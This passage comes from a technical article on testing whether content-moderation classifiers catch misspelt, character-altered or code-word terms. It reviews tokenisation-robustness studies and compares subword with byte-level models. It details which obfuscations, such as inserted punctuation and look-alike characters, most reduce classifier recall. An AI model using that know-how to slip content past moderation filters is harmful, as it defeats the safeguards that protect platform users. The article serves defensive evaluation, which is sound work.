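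The developer should also look at the new pieces. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but the typo "asssembly" becomes *ass* + *sembly*. The piece *sembly* is so rare that it may confuse some models. Because *ass* is a mild swear word, it could also lead a classifier for abusive language to flag a harmless post about furniture assembly.

Several results suggest that segmentation causes errors. Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenisers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that random character changes altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words at the same rate of damage. Models that shared a tokeniser also reacted more similarly to character changes than models with different tokenisers. A model that reads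 single characters stayed robust under the same training objective.

Tao and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a model can still get from a damaged word. They tested nine embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, on judging how similar two sentences are. The share of the original score that remained closely followed

share kept = e^(−kε)

where ε is the fraction of words or characters affected and *k* measures how fast the score falls. For dropped words, *k* was about 1.5 in all nine models. For changed characters, it ranged from 5.7 to 8.7. With 10% of words missing, the models would keep 86% of their score, and with 10% of characters changed, between 42% and 57%.

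However, changing 10% of characters damages far more than 10% of words. A five-letter word has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of containing at least one changed letter. Dropping 41% of words would leave the models with e^(−1.5 × 0.41) = 54% of their score, which is within the range for changed characters. So replacing a random letter in a word seems to do about as much harm as deleting the word, or somewhat more. This estimate ignores differences in word length, but it suggests these models get little information from the fragments of a damaged word.

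Tao and colleagues also found that removing a content word affected the vector more than respelling one, even when both changed the token sequence by the same amount. Losing meaning therefore affects the vector separately from how many tokens change.

In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) altered the questions in four benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics and programming. The models they tested included GPT-4 Turbo and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Larger models generally coped better, but models of every size lost accuracy when a program inserted, deleted or replaced characters. Shuffling the letters within words did less harm, even though it also breaks up tokens. One likely reason is that a shuffled word still has all its letters. But changing characters did more harm than similar changes to whole tokens, as the segmentation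 explanation would predict. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

A year earlier, in *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) had tried a more extreme version. They scrambled all the letters in every word of 418 sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and asked the models to restore the originals. GPT-4's answers needed about 96% fewer single-character edits to match the originals than the scrambled sentences did. GPT-3.5's answers needed 78% fewer, and those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, needed 19% fewer. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the open models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, reduced the number of edits at all.

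Familiar tokens can't explain GPT-4's success, because few of them survive a full scramble. The model must have inferred the words from their letters and from what was likely in the sentence. But results varied so much between models that a developer can't assume from GPT-4's 2023 result that a guard model with a few billion parameters has the same ability. Guard models are often small because they have to score every message.

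### Unseen synonyms and code words

To test semantic generalisation, the developer replaces "helmet" in the prohibited posts with a word such as "headgear". The word must not occur in the labelled training posts, and it must share no pieces with the terms that made those posts prohibited. It will have occurred in pre-training, which is acceptable because the developer wants to measure whether the classifier can use general knowledge of what "headgear" means to recognise a new kind of prohibited post.

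The test needs a control, because the rest of the post may be enough to trigger the classifier. The developer can put a permitted item into the same posts, such as "Selling my saddle, size medium, worn twice". If the classifier flags 85% of the headgear posts and 2% of the saddle posts, it distinguishes the two items. If it flags 60% of the saddle posts, it is mostly reacting to second-hand sales. The overall false-positive rate could still be as low as 1% if the permitted test messages include few sales.

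A code word is a harder test. If forum members start writing "melon" for "helmet", the segmentation is intact, but the token's vector represents a fruit, which misleads the classifier. Unless its developers have already given it the code word's meaning, the classifier can infer that meaning only from the surrounding words or earlier messages.

Some posts don't contain enough information to show whether a word is being used as code. A reader may work out that "Selling my melon, size medium, worn twice" isn't about fruit. But "Melon for sale, message me" could be about fruit or something else, and a classifier that misses it hasn't necessarily failed to understand the text. People who don't know the code should therefore read the test posts first. The developer can then report recall separately for the posts these readers understood and the posts they didn't.

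The test should also include real posts about melons, to measure false positives. A cycling forum may have plenty of them in discussions of what to eat on long rides.

Each code word can test semantic generalisation only once. After moderators add labelled "melon" posts to the training data, the classifier can learn to associate that token with the prohibited category. This makes the classifier more useful, but detecting "melon" posts no longer shows that it can infer an unfamiliar meaning.

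### The altered term with and without context

The fourth test compares the misspelt term posted alone with the same term in a full post. The one-word posts need their own permitted examples, such as other misspelt words posted alone, because a threshold chosen for full posts may not suit one-word posts.

A third version shows how much the context can do without the term. Cao and colleagues used this idea when they asked models questions about scrambled passages. They also replaced the scrambled words with random letters, which gave the accuracy a model could reach without reading those words. Their measure was

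(accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) ÷ (accuracy with original text − accuracy with random letters)

GPT-4 scored 87.8% with every word scrambled. The same formula works for a classifier if recall replaces accuracy and random letters replace only the prohibited term.

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, varied spelling and context separately. They took words of at least ten letters that are normally a single token, such as "relationship", and scrambled some of the inner letters. They then replaced none, some or all of the other words in the sentence with underscores. At each layer of three Llama models, they measured the cosine similarity (1 means two vectors point the same way) between the vector at the scrambled word's last token and the vector of the intact word.

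The similarity was close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were out of order, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the context made almost no difference in either case. The models recovered the word from its spelling, and did not rely more on context when more letters were out of order.

This is evidence against the idea that models use context to recover a misspelled word's meaning, but it doesn't show that a classifier ignores context. Wei and colleagues measured the vector at the misspelled word, which in these models can't include information from later text. In "Selling my hlemet, size medium, worn twice", the vector at "hlemet" is computed without the words that follow it. A guard model classifies the post after processing all of it, so it could flag the post correctly without recovering the meaning of "hlemet". The study also tested only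 long English words whose first and last letters stayed in place.

Cao and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to a classifier. They trained linear probes to answer questions about dialogues from the internal states of Llama 2 models at the end of the input. The probes did better when only 20% or 50% of the words were scrambled than when all of them were, which Cao and colleagues attribute partly to the intact context. But the partly scrambled dialogues also contained fewer scrambled words, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of context from the effect of having less scrambled text.

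A classifier gets the least help from context when technical names appear in isolation, such as in a message that is only one drug name or a list of names. A list may show that every item is a medicine, but not which medicine a misspelt entry refers to. Spelling is then almost the only evidence, and it can be ambiguous. "Clonidine", a blood-pressure drug, and "quinidine", a heart drug, share their last six letters. If a typo damages the start of the word, even a model that can correctly describe both drugs may not be able to identify which one the writer meant.

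Auditing a technical vocabulary matters most for messages like these. A classifier that correctly handles misspelt names in full sentences may still fail on the same names in a list, so a developer should report results for sentences and lists separately.

### A worked decomposition

Suppose the helmet classifier gives the following results on 1,000 prohibited posts, with the threshold set each time for a false-positive rate of 1%.

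| Version of the posts | Recall |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 |
| Forced re-segmentation of the term | 0.80 |
| Misspelt term | 0.60 |
| Unseen synonym | 0.85 |
| Random letters in place of the term | 0.50 |
| Misspelt term alone, without the rest of the post | 0.20 |

The misspelling lowers recall by 0.35. Re-segmentation without any change of letters lowers it by 0.15, which leaves 0.20 for the changed letters:

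0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15

0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

On this evidence, segmentation alone accounts for at most roughly 0.15 of the 0.35 loss, or 43%. This is a rough maximum because part of the 0.15 may come from the unfamiliarity of forced splits. The tokeniser never produces *hel* + *met* for "helmet", so the model never saw that sequence in training, although it may have seen common misspellings, which occur in pre-training text. Zheng and colleagues found that models mistake forced splits for misspellings, which is another reason to treat the figure as too high.

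The figure could also be too low, because the two kinds of damage may interact. A model might recognise "helmet" from unfamiliar pieces when all the letters are correct, and might tolerate a wrong letter when most of the pieces are familiar, but fail when both problems occur together, as they often do in real misspellings. The combination then causes the extra loss, but subtracting one recall from another attributes all of it to the letters.

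One way to check for this is to split both the correct and the misspelt term into single characters, so that they have the same kind of tokens and differ only in their letters. If recall is 0.76 for the correct spelling and 0.54 for the misspelling, changing the letters reduces recall by 0.22, close to the earlier estimate of 0.20. If the difference is only 0.10, the effects overlap, and segmentation may account for more than 0.15 of the original loss.

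The synonym "headgear" contains none of the term's familiar pieces, yet it lowers recall by only 0.10, compared with 0.35 for the misspelling. The absence of familiar pieces therefore can't be the whole problem. The classifier seems to recognise the category but often can't identify the misspelt word.

The random-letter version makes this clearer. With no usable term at all, the classifier still catches half of the posts from context. The term can therefore add at most 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 to recall, and each altered version keeps part of that contribution:

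- forced re-segmentation: (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.45 = 67%
- unseen synonym: (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ 0.45 = 78%
- misspelling: (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.45 = 22%

Finally, the developer can check whether context helps the classifier to read the misspelling. It catches 20% of posts from the misspelt word alone and 50% from the context alone. If these were two independent chances to catch each post, together they would catch

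1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

This equals the recall on the full misspelt posts, so there is no sign that context helps decode the word. Higher recall on the full posts would suggest that it does, although two weak signals could also add up to a score above the threshold without any decoding.

### Typos and punctuation in a classifier with retrieved examples

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested Class-RAG, Meta's moderation classifier, which receives additional information about meaning. It combines a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a library of labelled examples. For each new text, an embedding model finds the most similar safe and unsafe examples, and the Llama model uses them to classify the text.

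The researchers altered texts in eight ways and varied the number of retrieved examples. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the curve shows how it changes as a lower threshold raises recall, the share of unsafe texts that are flagged. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while random scoring gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of texts that are unsafe. The table shows some of the results on I2P++, a set of photo captions and prompts for image generators.

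| Alteration | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.839 |
| Typos | 0.236 | 0.779 |
| Split words | 0.305 | 0.724 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.202 | 0.540 |
| Inserted punctuation | 0.227 | 0.354 |

The examples helped with unaltered text too, so the rise from 0.236 to 0.779 isn't all due to better handling of typos. But the gap did narrow, with the score on typos rising from 63% of the score on unaltered text without examples to 93% with eight. For inserted punctuation, the same percentage fell from 60% to 42%.

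It would be easy to conclude that examples supply meaning, which helps with typos but can't repair the broken segmentation that punctuation causes. There are at least three other possible reasons for the difference:

- The program may have done more damage with punctuation. In the example that Chen and colleagues give, "Hello world" with a typo becomes "Hello worls", while the punctuated version has marks inside both words.
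- The embedding model also has to read the altered text. If it can't, it may retrieve irrelevant examples, and the classifier may fail because of a bad search.
- The unsafe texts in I2P++ are prompts for image generators, while the safe ones are photo captions. The added examples came partly from the same sources, so they may have helped the classifier to recognise the style of each source. A typo leaves the style visible, but punctuation throughout the text may hide it.

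Another result in the same study counts against the simple explanation. On test data similar to the training data, the order was reversed. Class-RAG scored 1.000 with inserted punctuation and 0.877 with typos, and the plain Llama 3 classifier scored 0.999 and 0.811. Punctuation inside words evidently doesn't make text unreadable to this model in general.

To test whether the search is at fault, a developer could give the classifier the altered text with the examples retrieved for the clean text. A large improvement in the score would show that the embedding model had failed to find the right examples. If the score stayed low, the classifier itself would be the problem.

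Retrieved examples also make it harder to tell whether a classifier generalises from meaning. Chen and colleagues reversed the labels on the examples in the library and removed the accompanying explanations. The classifier then changed its verdict to "unsafe" for more than 99% of the safe texts it had judged correctly, and to "safe" for 12% of the unsafe texts it had judged correctly. For safe texts, the verdict depended almost entirely on the labels of similar examples. The system still uses meaning to find those examples, but a correct verdict doesn't show that the classifier worked out the category for itself.

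This can help an operator. Chen and colleagues report that a change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, so moderators could add a few "melon" posts soon after discovering the code. However, AUPRC can't show whether adding them would cause more false positives at the operator's threshold, because it measures how well the classifier ranks unsafe texts above safe ones and stays the same if every altered text's score rises by the same amount.

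### When each explanation fits

The combination of results is more useful than any one of them.

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Forced splits cost nearly as much recall as misspellings | Segmentation |
| Forced splits and synonyms cost little, but misspellings cost a lot | The model can't identify the misspelt word |
| Forced splits cost little, but synonyms cost a lot | The classifier learned particular terms and not the category |
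| Random letters in place of the term cost little | The rest of the post decides the verdict, so permitted posts with similar wording may cause false positives |

When a capable instruction-tuned model detects an obfuscated ordinary word in a full message, meaning usually explains the success better than segmentation does. Zheng and colleagues' results show that such models don't need a word's normal tokens, and a full message gives them other evidence of the topic. Familiar pieces are more likely to matter with a small classifier, a short message or a rare technical name, because the model is less able to rebuild the word or has less context to make up for it.

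The evidence for classifiers is less direct than the evidence for general language models. Zheng and colleagues changed the segmentation without changing the text, but they tested question answering and similar tasks. Chen and colleagues tested a moderation classifier, Class-RAG, but every alteration that affected its tokens also changed the text. Forcing a different segmentation of the same Class-RAG test prompts would show how segmentation alone affects a moderation classifier. A developer with access to the model's weights could do this without any training.

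## Choosing between subword, character and byte input

If forced splits greatly reduce a classifier's recall, the developer can switch to a model that reads single characters or bytes, such as ByT5. Such a model receives a misspelled word almost unchanged, but it has to process a longer input, and there are fewer pre-trained models of this kind to choose from. Controlled tests suggest that the switch improves robustness, but unevenly and by less than one would expect given how little the input changes.

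### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to measure the effect of the tokeniser alone. Its fourteen models have the same architecture, with about one billion parameters outside the embedding tables. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens from the same collection of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Models whose vocabularies shared a token started with the same random vector for it.

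The test has about 5,000 multiple-choice items, based on easy questions such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated 40 of these questions and altered them in ways that occur in real use, such as typing errors and missing accents. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. For each kind of alteration, the researchers calculated a relative drop in accuracy:

drop = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

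Drops are relative, so a model that falls from 90% to 72% has a drop of 0.20. In the table, "noise" covers typos, missing letters and spaces, scanning errors and look-alike characters. "Styled Unicode" means decorative characters such as circled or script letters. The last column averages eleven categories, including eight that the table doesn't show.

| Tokeniser | Algorithm | Clean accuracy | Drop, English spelling and grammar | Drop, English noise | Drop, styled Unicode | Average drop |
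|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | Its own | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | Unigram | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM | BPE | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | Bytes | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Comma | BPE | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
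| GPT-2 | BPE | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Phi-3 | BPE | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2 | Unigram or BPE | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 | BPE | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Aya | BPE | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | BPE | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Average | | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

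TokenMonster, an English-only tokeniser with 32,000 entries, had the smallest average drop. Altıntaş and colleagues think its consistency explains this. Many tokenisers have one token for "hello" at the start of a line and another for "hello" after a space, and Gemma-2 has more for the capitalised forms. TokenMonster treats these variants alike, so the model sees the same input more often.

However, the TokenMonster model was also the least accurate on clean text, which a relative drop hides. It answered 88% of the clean English questions correctly, while the Llama-3.2 version answered all of them. Applying each model's drop for English noise gives approximately

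TokenMonster: 0.88 × (1 − 0.10) = 79%

Llama-3.2: 1.00 × (1 − 0.15) = 85%

so the model with the larger drop would still answer more of the altered questions. One of the study's side experiments makes the same point more sharply. The researchers applied a method that calculates byte-by-byte probabilities from a finished subword model, in this case the Gemma-2 version. Its average drop improved from 0.26 to 0.17, but its clean accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. On altered text that works out at about 54%, compared with 64% before. A developer who compares tokenisers should therefore look at accuracy on altered text as well as the drop.

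Most of the differences in the last column are also too small to rank the tokenisers. When the researchers trained the Llama-3.2 version from three random starting points, its average drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Twelve of the fourteen tokenisers fall between 0.22 and 0.26.

### Byte input on English text

ByT5 is the only tokeniser in the set that passes raw bytes to the model. Its drop of 0.04 on English spelling and grammar errors was the smallest of any tokeniser, but its drop on English noise was close to the average.

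| Alteration of English text | ByT5 | Average of all fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Missing letters | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Typos | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Neighbouring key pressed | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Missing spaces | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Spaces between letters | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Hyphens between letters | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The results for typos and neighbouring keys are surprising, because these errors leave most of a word's bytes intact. A likely reason is that the model must also have learned to treat a slight misspelling as the same word, and mostly clean training text contains few examples of this. Byte input does not help with spaces or hyphens between letters, because they separate bytes that are usually adjacent in the training text.

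The comparison may be unfair to ByT5. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, but a byte covers much less text than a subword token, so the ByT5 model trained on 100 gigabytes of text while the others trained on between 216 and 477. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text and found similar drops, but all four used subword tokenisers.

Some errors have little to do with segmentation. Changing "week" to "weak" in the question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly, though each word has its own token. For a subword model, this change is more like substituting a sound-alike word than making a typo.

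On styled Unicode, the byte model did no better than average. XGLM had a drop of only 0.11, compared with an average of 0.53. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to Unicode normalisation in XGLM's tokeniser rather than to how it splits words.

### Larger models and longer training

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser affects robustness more than model size or training length does. They trained the Llama-3.2 version in three sizes, and the average drop was 0.26 with 300 million parameters, 0.26 with one billion and 0.22 with seven billion. But noise, the category closest to obfuscated terms, was an exception.

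| Parameters | Average drop | English noise | Noise in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On English noise, the largest model's drop was less than half the smallest model's. The two drops differed by 0.11, slightly more than the 0.09 between the best and worst of the fourteen tokenisers on the same noise.

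Longer training appears to help too. On the same test, 20 released models, most of them trained on far more text, had an average drop of 0.06 on English noise. Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, had a drop of 0.02, compared with 0.16 for the TokSuite model with the same tokeniser. The two also differ in size and training data, so the amount of training may not explain the whole gap. Styled Unicode remained difficult for the released models, with an average drop of 0.46.

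A larger or better-trained base model may improve detection of ordinary typos in English more than a different tokeniser would. Decorative characters still need to be normalised, however large or well trained the model is.

TokSuite doesn't show how large any of these effects would be in a content classifier, because its fourteen models are base models that choose between given answers, and none was fine-tuned to detect anything. Their tokenisers also differ in several ways at once, including algorithm, vocabulary size, normalisation and the text used to build the vocabulary. The study can therefore show that one tokeniser did better than another, but usually not which feature was responsible.

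### Models that read characters or bytes

CANINE, an early alternative to subword encoders, reads Unicode code points, the numbers that identify characters. ByT5 reads bytes. The two inputs are nearly equivalent for plain English letters, since each letter is one code point and one byte, but they differ for other scripts. If someone types "helmet" with one Cyrillic "е", CANINE still receives six units, one of them unfamiliar in that position. ByT5 receives seven, because the Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, and the other five are unchanged. Neither model has built-in information that the two letters look alike.

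CharacterBERT keeps the word as its unit. A small network builds a vector for each word directly from its letters, so the model needs no vocabulary of word pieces, and each word or punctuation mark takes up one position in the input. A typo changes the word's vector without splitting the word across several positions, but a space inside the word still splits it.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) presents a similar compromise for language models with ordinary tokenisers. It replaces the embedding table with vectors calculated from each token's bytes, so tokens with similar spelling get related vectors. The input stays as short as before. The tokeniser will still split a misspelled word differently, but the vectors for the new pieces will contain information about their letters.

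Despite its name, "byte-level BPE" gives a model subword input, because it starts from bytes and merges them into longer tokens before the model receives them. The Icelandic encoders in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), for example, use byte-level BPE with 32,768 entries and average 1.54 tokens per word. A developer can check whether a model takes byte input by running its tokeniser on a common word such as "helmet". If the word comes back as one token, the model does not take byte input.

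### Perspective's character-level model

The most thorough test of byte input in a real moderation system comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective API. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a new model for the service. The model uses a design called Charformer, which reads bytes and learns during training how to group them.

1. The model looks up a vector for each byte and mixes in some information from neighbouring bytes.
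2. It forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, and combines the vectors in each block into one.
3. A small scoring layer gives every block a number. At each position, a softmax turns the numbers for the four block sizes into weights that add up to 1.
4. The new vector for the position is the weighted sum of the four blocks that contain it.
5. The model averages neighbouring positions in pairs, which halves the length of the input.

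Suppose the weights at the letter "m" in "helmet" are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 for blocks of one to four bytes. The vector at that position is then

*x* = 0.1 *x*₁ + 0.2 *x*₂ + 0.2 *x*₃ + 0.5 *x*₄

where *x*₄ comes from the four-byte block around the "m". A subword tokeniser makes a single choice that training can't change. Here the weights are part of the model, so each labelled comment can slightly adjust how it groups letters.

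On clean comments, the new model was better overall but slightly worse in English. Across 12 languages, its smaller version had an average AUC-ROC of 91.0, compared with 84.0 for a multilingual BERT with a custom 200,000-entry vocabulary. AUC-ROC is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On English alone, BERT scored 98.2 and the new model scored 97.7.

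Lees and colleagues tested obfuscation on English comments from the public Civil Comments dataset. A program replaced each letter, with a fixed probability, by a readable substitute from a hand-made list. They raised the probability from 0 to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. None of the models had trained on text altered this way. All the models did about equally well on unaltered text. At every other level the byte model scored highest, although its score also fell as the probability rose.

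These alterations are severe. At 30%, a five-letter word has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of staying intact, and at 50% only 3%. Lees and colleagues say they designed the test to compare models, not to imitate what people do.

The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on comments altered at the 30% level. The byte model scored 86.0, fully recovering its score on unaltered comments. mT5-small, a multilingual subword model with about 45% more parameters, scored 84.5, which was 2.1 points below its score on unaltered comments. Fine-tuning therefore recovered most of the subword model's loss too, leaving the byte model 1.5 points ahead.

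The byte model had also pre-trained on 4.6 billion online comments, which probably include many disguised words, while mT5-small had not. The comments can't explain the byte model's lead over the multilingual BERT model in the first part of the test, because both had pre-trained on them. Differences in architecture and training method could still explain some of that lead. AUC-ROC doesn't show how recall and the false-positive rate changed at a fixed threshold.

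After training on examples of hate expressed with emoji, the byte model classified 90.0% of a test set correctly, compared with 86.0% for mT5-small. But on unaltered hateful tweets, mT5-small was slightly better, with a macro F1 score of 53.9 compared with 53.3.

Jigsaw deployed a larger version of the model in December 2021 for ten new languages. It kept English and the other languages Perspective already supported on their existing models, but planned to move them later. The 14-point loss that Ye and colleagues measured on English comments may therefore apply to an older design.

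Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research. A developer can still copy the published design, but the service itself is no longer a sound basis for a new system.

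### Grouping bytes into patches

Plain byte input is expensive because the whole model runs at every byte. Newer designs use small networks to read the bytes and run the large network only once per group of bytes, or patch. In *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), a separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters estimates how hard each next byte is to predict, and a new patch starts wherever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The cost is then approximately

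cost per byte = (cost of one step of the large network ÷ bytes per patch) + cost of the small networks

The average patch in the main experiment was 4.5 bytes long, almost the same as the average Llama 3 token (4.4 bytes), so the large network took about as many steps as it would with subword tokens. With patches of 8 bytes, the compute needed to run the model would fall by nearly half.

The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same amount of computation. The patch-based model averaged 61.1 on seven standard tests, and the one with Llama 3's tokeniser averaged 60.0. Part of the patch-based model's score came from a lower patching threshold at test time, which shortened the patches and slowed the model.

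They also altered the text of HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the best of four continuations of a short passage. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16 times as much data.

| Text | Llama 3 tokeniser, 1 trillion tokens | Byte patches, same data | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Average of five alterations | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
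| Dropped characters | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Repeated characters | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| Capitals with a space after each letter | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |

A model that takes byte patches as input was 7.4 points more accurate on altered text than a subword model trained on the same amount of data. A subword model trained on much more data matched its average and did better on spaced-out letters. Byte input may therefore be most useful to a developer who can't afford a heavily trained base model. But the extra training did not make the subword model as good at spelling. When tested on spelling out words, the patch-based model was right 99.9% of the time and its subword counterpart 1.1%.

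*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net, which learns where to place chunk boundaries during its own training, without a separate model. All the byte-level models in the study were more robust on altered HellaSwag than a subword model trained with the same data and computation. The best H-Net averaged 40.9% over five alterations, ranging from 31.1% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 25%, so even the most robust model retained little of its ability on the hardest alterations. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that a related design did better than Llama 3.2 on both clean and altered text.

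Most of these results come from the models' developers, and an outside test was less favourable. Altıntaş and colleagues ran the TokSuite questions on a one-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer. Its average drop was 0.21, the same as for Meta's Llama 3.2 of similar size, and its drop on English noise was 0.06, compared with Llama's 0.08. Bolmo-1B, another patch-based byte model, had a drop of 0.23 on English noise, larger than that of any of the fourteen TokSuite models. These models were trained on different data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of patches.

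Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned patches are a form of tokenisation and inherit some of its weaknesses. This is plausible because the Byte Latent Transformer starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. A misspelling can therefore start a new patch in the middle of a word, much as a typo causes a subword tokeniser to split the word. Unlike a subword model, though, the Byte Latent Transformer still has access to the bytes inside each patch.

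Byte input seems to help more when the model also trains on altered text. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), researchers converted the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 into a byte-level model, then fine-tuned both versions on altered HellaSwag questions. Before fine-tuning, the byte version scored only about two points higher than the subword version on text with a space after each character. Fine-tuning raised the byte version's score on this text from 48.8% to 56.1%, while the subword version stayed at 46.6% after ten passes through the training data. Fine-tuning also lowered the subword version's score on clean text by 1.9 points, while the byte version ended with nearly the same clean-text score as the original subword model.

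Tao and colleagues also found that training can matter more than architecture. Eight encoders with different kinds of pre-training lost accuracy at different rates as noise increased. After a short round of contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related texts similar vectors, they lost accuracy at nearly the same rate. Comparing a byte-level encoder with a subword encoder can therefore be misleading if their training also differs.

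### Unigram compared with BPE and WordPiece

A developer who keeps subword input can still choose between segmentation algorithms. A 2025 security paper reported that classifiers with Unigram tokenisers withstood one kind of alteration that affected those with BPE or WordPiece, but noted that other alterations target Unigram models. This result is therefore weak support for the advice, given in some places, that Unigram is generally safer.

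In principle, Unigram and WordPiece should split altered words differently. Because Unigram compares segmentations of the whole word, it can sometimes keep a familiar piece that WordPiece's longest-match search would lose. But a single wrong letter can also change which segmentation is most probable, and so alter pieces elsewhere in the word.

The TokSuite results don't show a general advantage for Unigram. Gemma-2 has a separate row in this table because its developers describe the tokeniser as Unigram, while the version on Hugging Face uses BPE. The BPE figures are averages over the other nine BPE tokenisers.

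| Algorithm | Average drop | Average drop without styled Unicode | Drop on English noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram (XGLM) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Unigram or BPE (Gemma-2) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| WordPiece (mBERT) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| BPE (nine tokenisers) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

XGLM's good overall result depends on its normalisation. Without the styled Unicode category, its average drop is slightly larger than those of WordPiece and the BPE group. It did better than most on English noise, but Comma, a BPE tokeniser, had a drop of 0.11 there. With only one undisputed Unigram tokeniser and one WordPiece tokeniser, the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of their other differences. A fair test would train all three algorithms on the same text, with the same vocabulary size and normalisation. Until then, a developer has little reason to replace a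 good base model just because it uses BPE.

### Costs in a working classifier

Byte input changes where a model's parameters go. The multilingual BERT that Lees and colleagues used for comparison has 200,000 vocabulary entries with 768 numbers each, so its embedding table takes up

200,000 × 768 = 153.6 million

of its 235 million parameters. A byte model needs only a few hundred rows. The smaller Perspective model has 102 million parameters in total and 24 layers, twice as many layers as the BERT model.

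The longer input offsets some of this saving. In TokSuite, ByT5 used 4.4 tokens per English word, while the other tokenisers used between 1.1 and 1.8. The Perspective model took at most 512 bytes per input in training, or roughly 95 English words including spaces. A classifier with that limit suits comments but has to process longer documents in sections.

Lees and colleagues made an ordinary byte-level T5 model faster with two changes. Grouping the bytes sped up fine-tuning from 18.3 to 26.5 steps per second, and replacing the part that generates text with a simple scoring layer raised this to 32.9. In a load test, the smaller model handled 1,000 requests per second on one of Google's TPU chips, with a median delay of 45 milliseconds. Byte input can therefore be fast enough for live moderation, at least for short comments and a model of about 100 million parameters.

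Pre-training is a larger obstacle. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes byte-level models as consistently less efficient to train than subword models and worse on downstream tasks. The Byte Latent Transformer results suggest that patches can close this gap, but that model and H-Net are both text generators. A developer who wants a small encoder to fine-tune is therefore mostly limited to the older character and byte models, and may lose some accuracy on clean text.

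Using both kinds of model can limit the cost. Suppose a byte classifier costs four times as much per message as a subword classifier. Replacing one with the other would quadruple the bill. If the subword classifier instead reads everything, and the byte classifier rereads only the 5% of messages whose words split into unusually many tokens, the cost per message is

1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2

times that of the subword classifier alone. This selection would miss code words and misspellings that form another real word, but byte input has no particular advantage on those. It would also pick out harmless messages with rare names or foreign words, so the developer should measure the false-positive rate of the two classifiers together.

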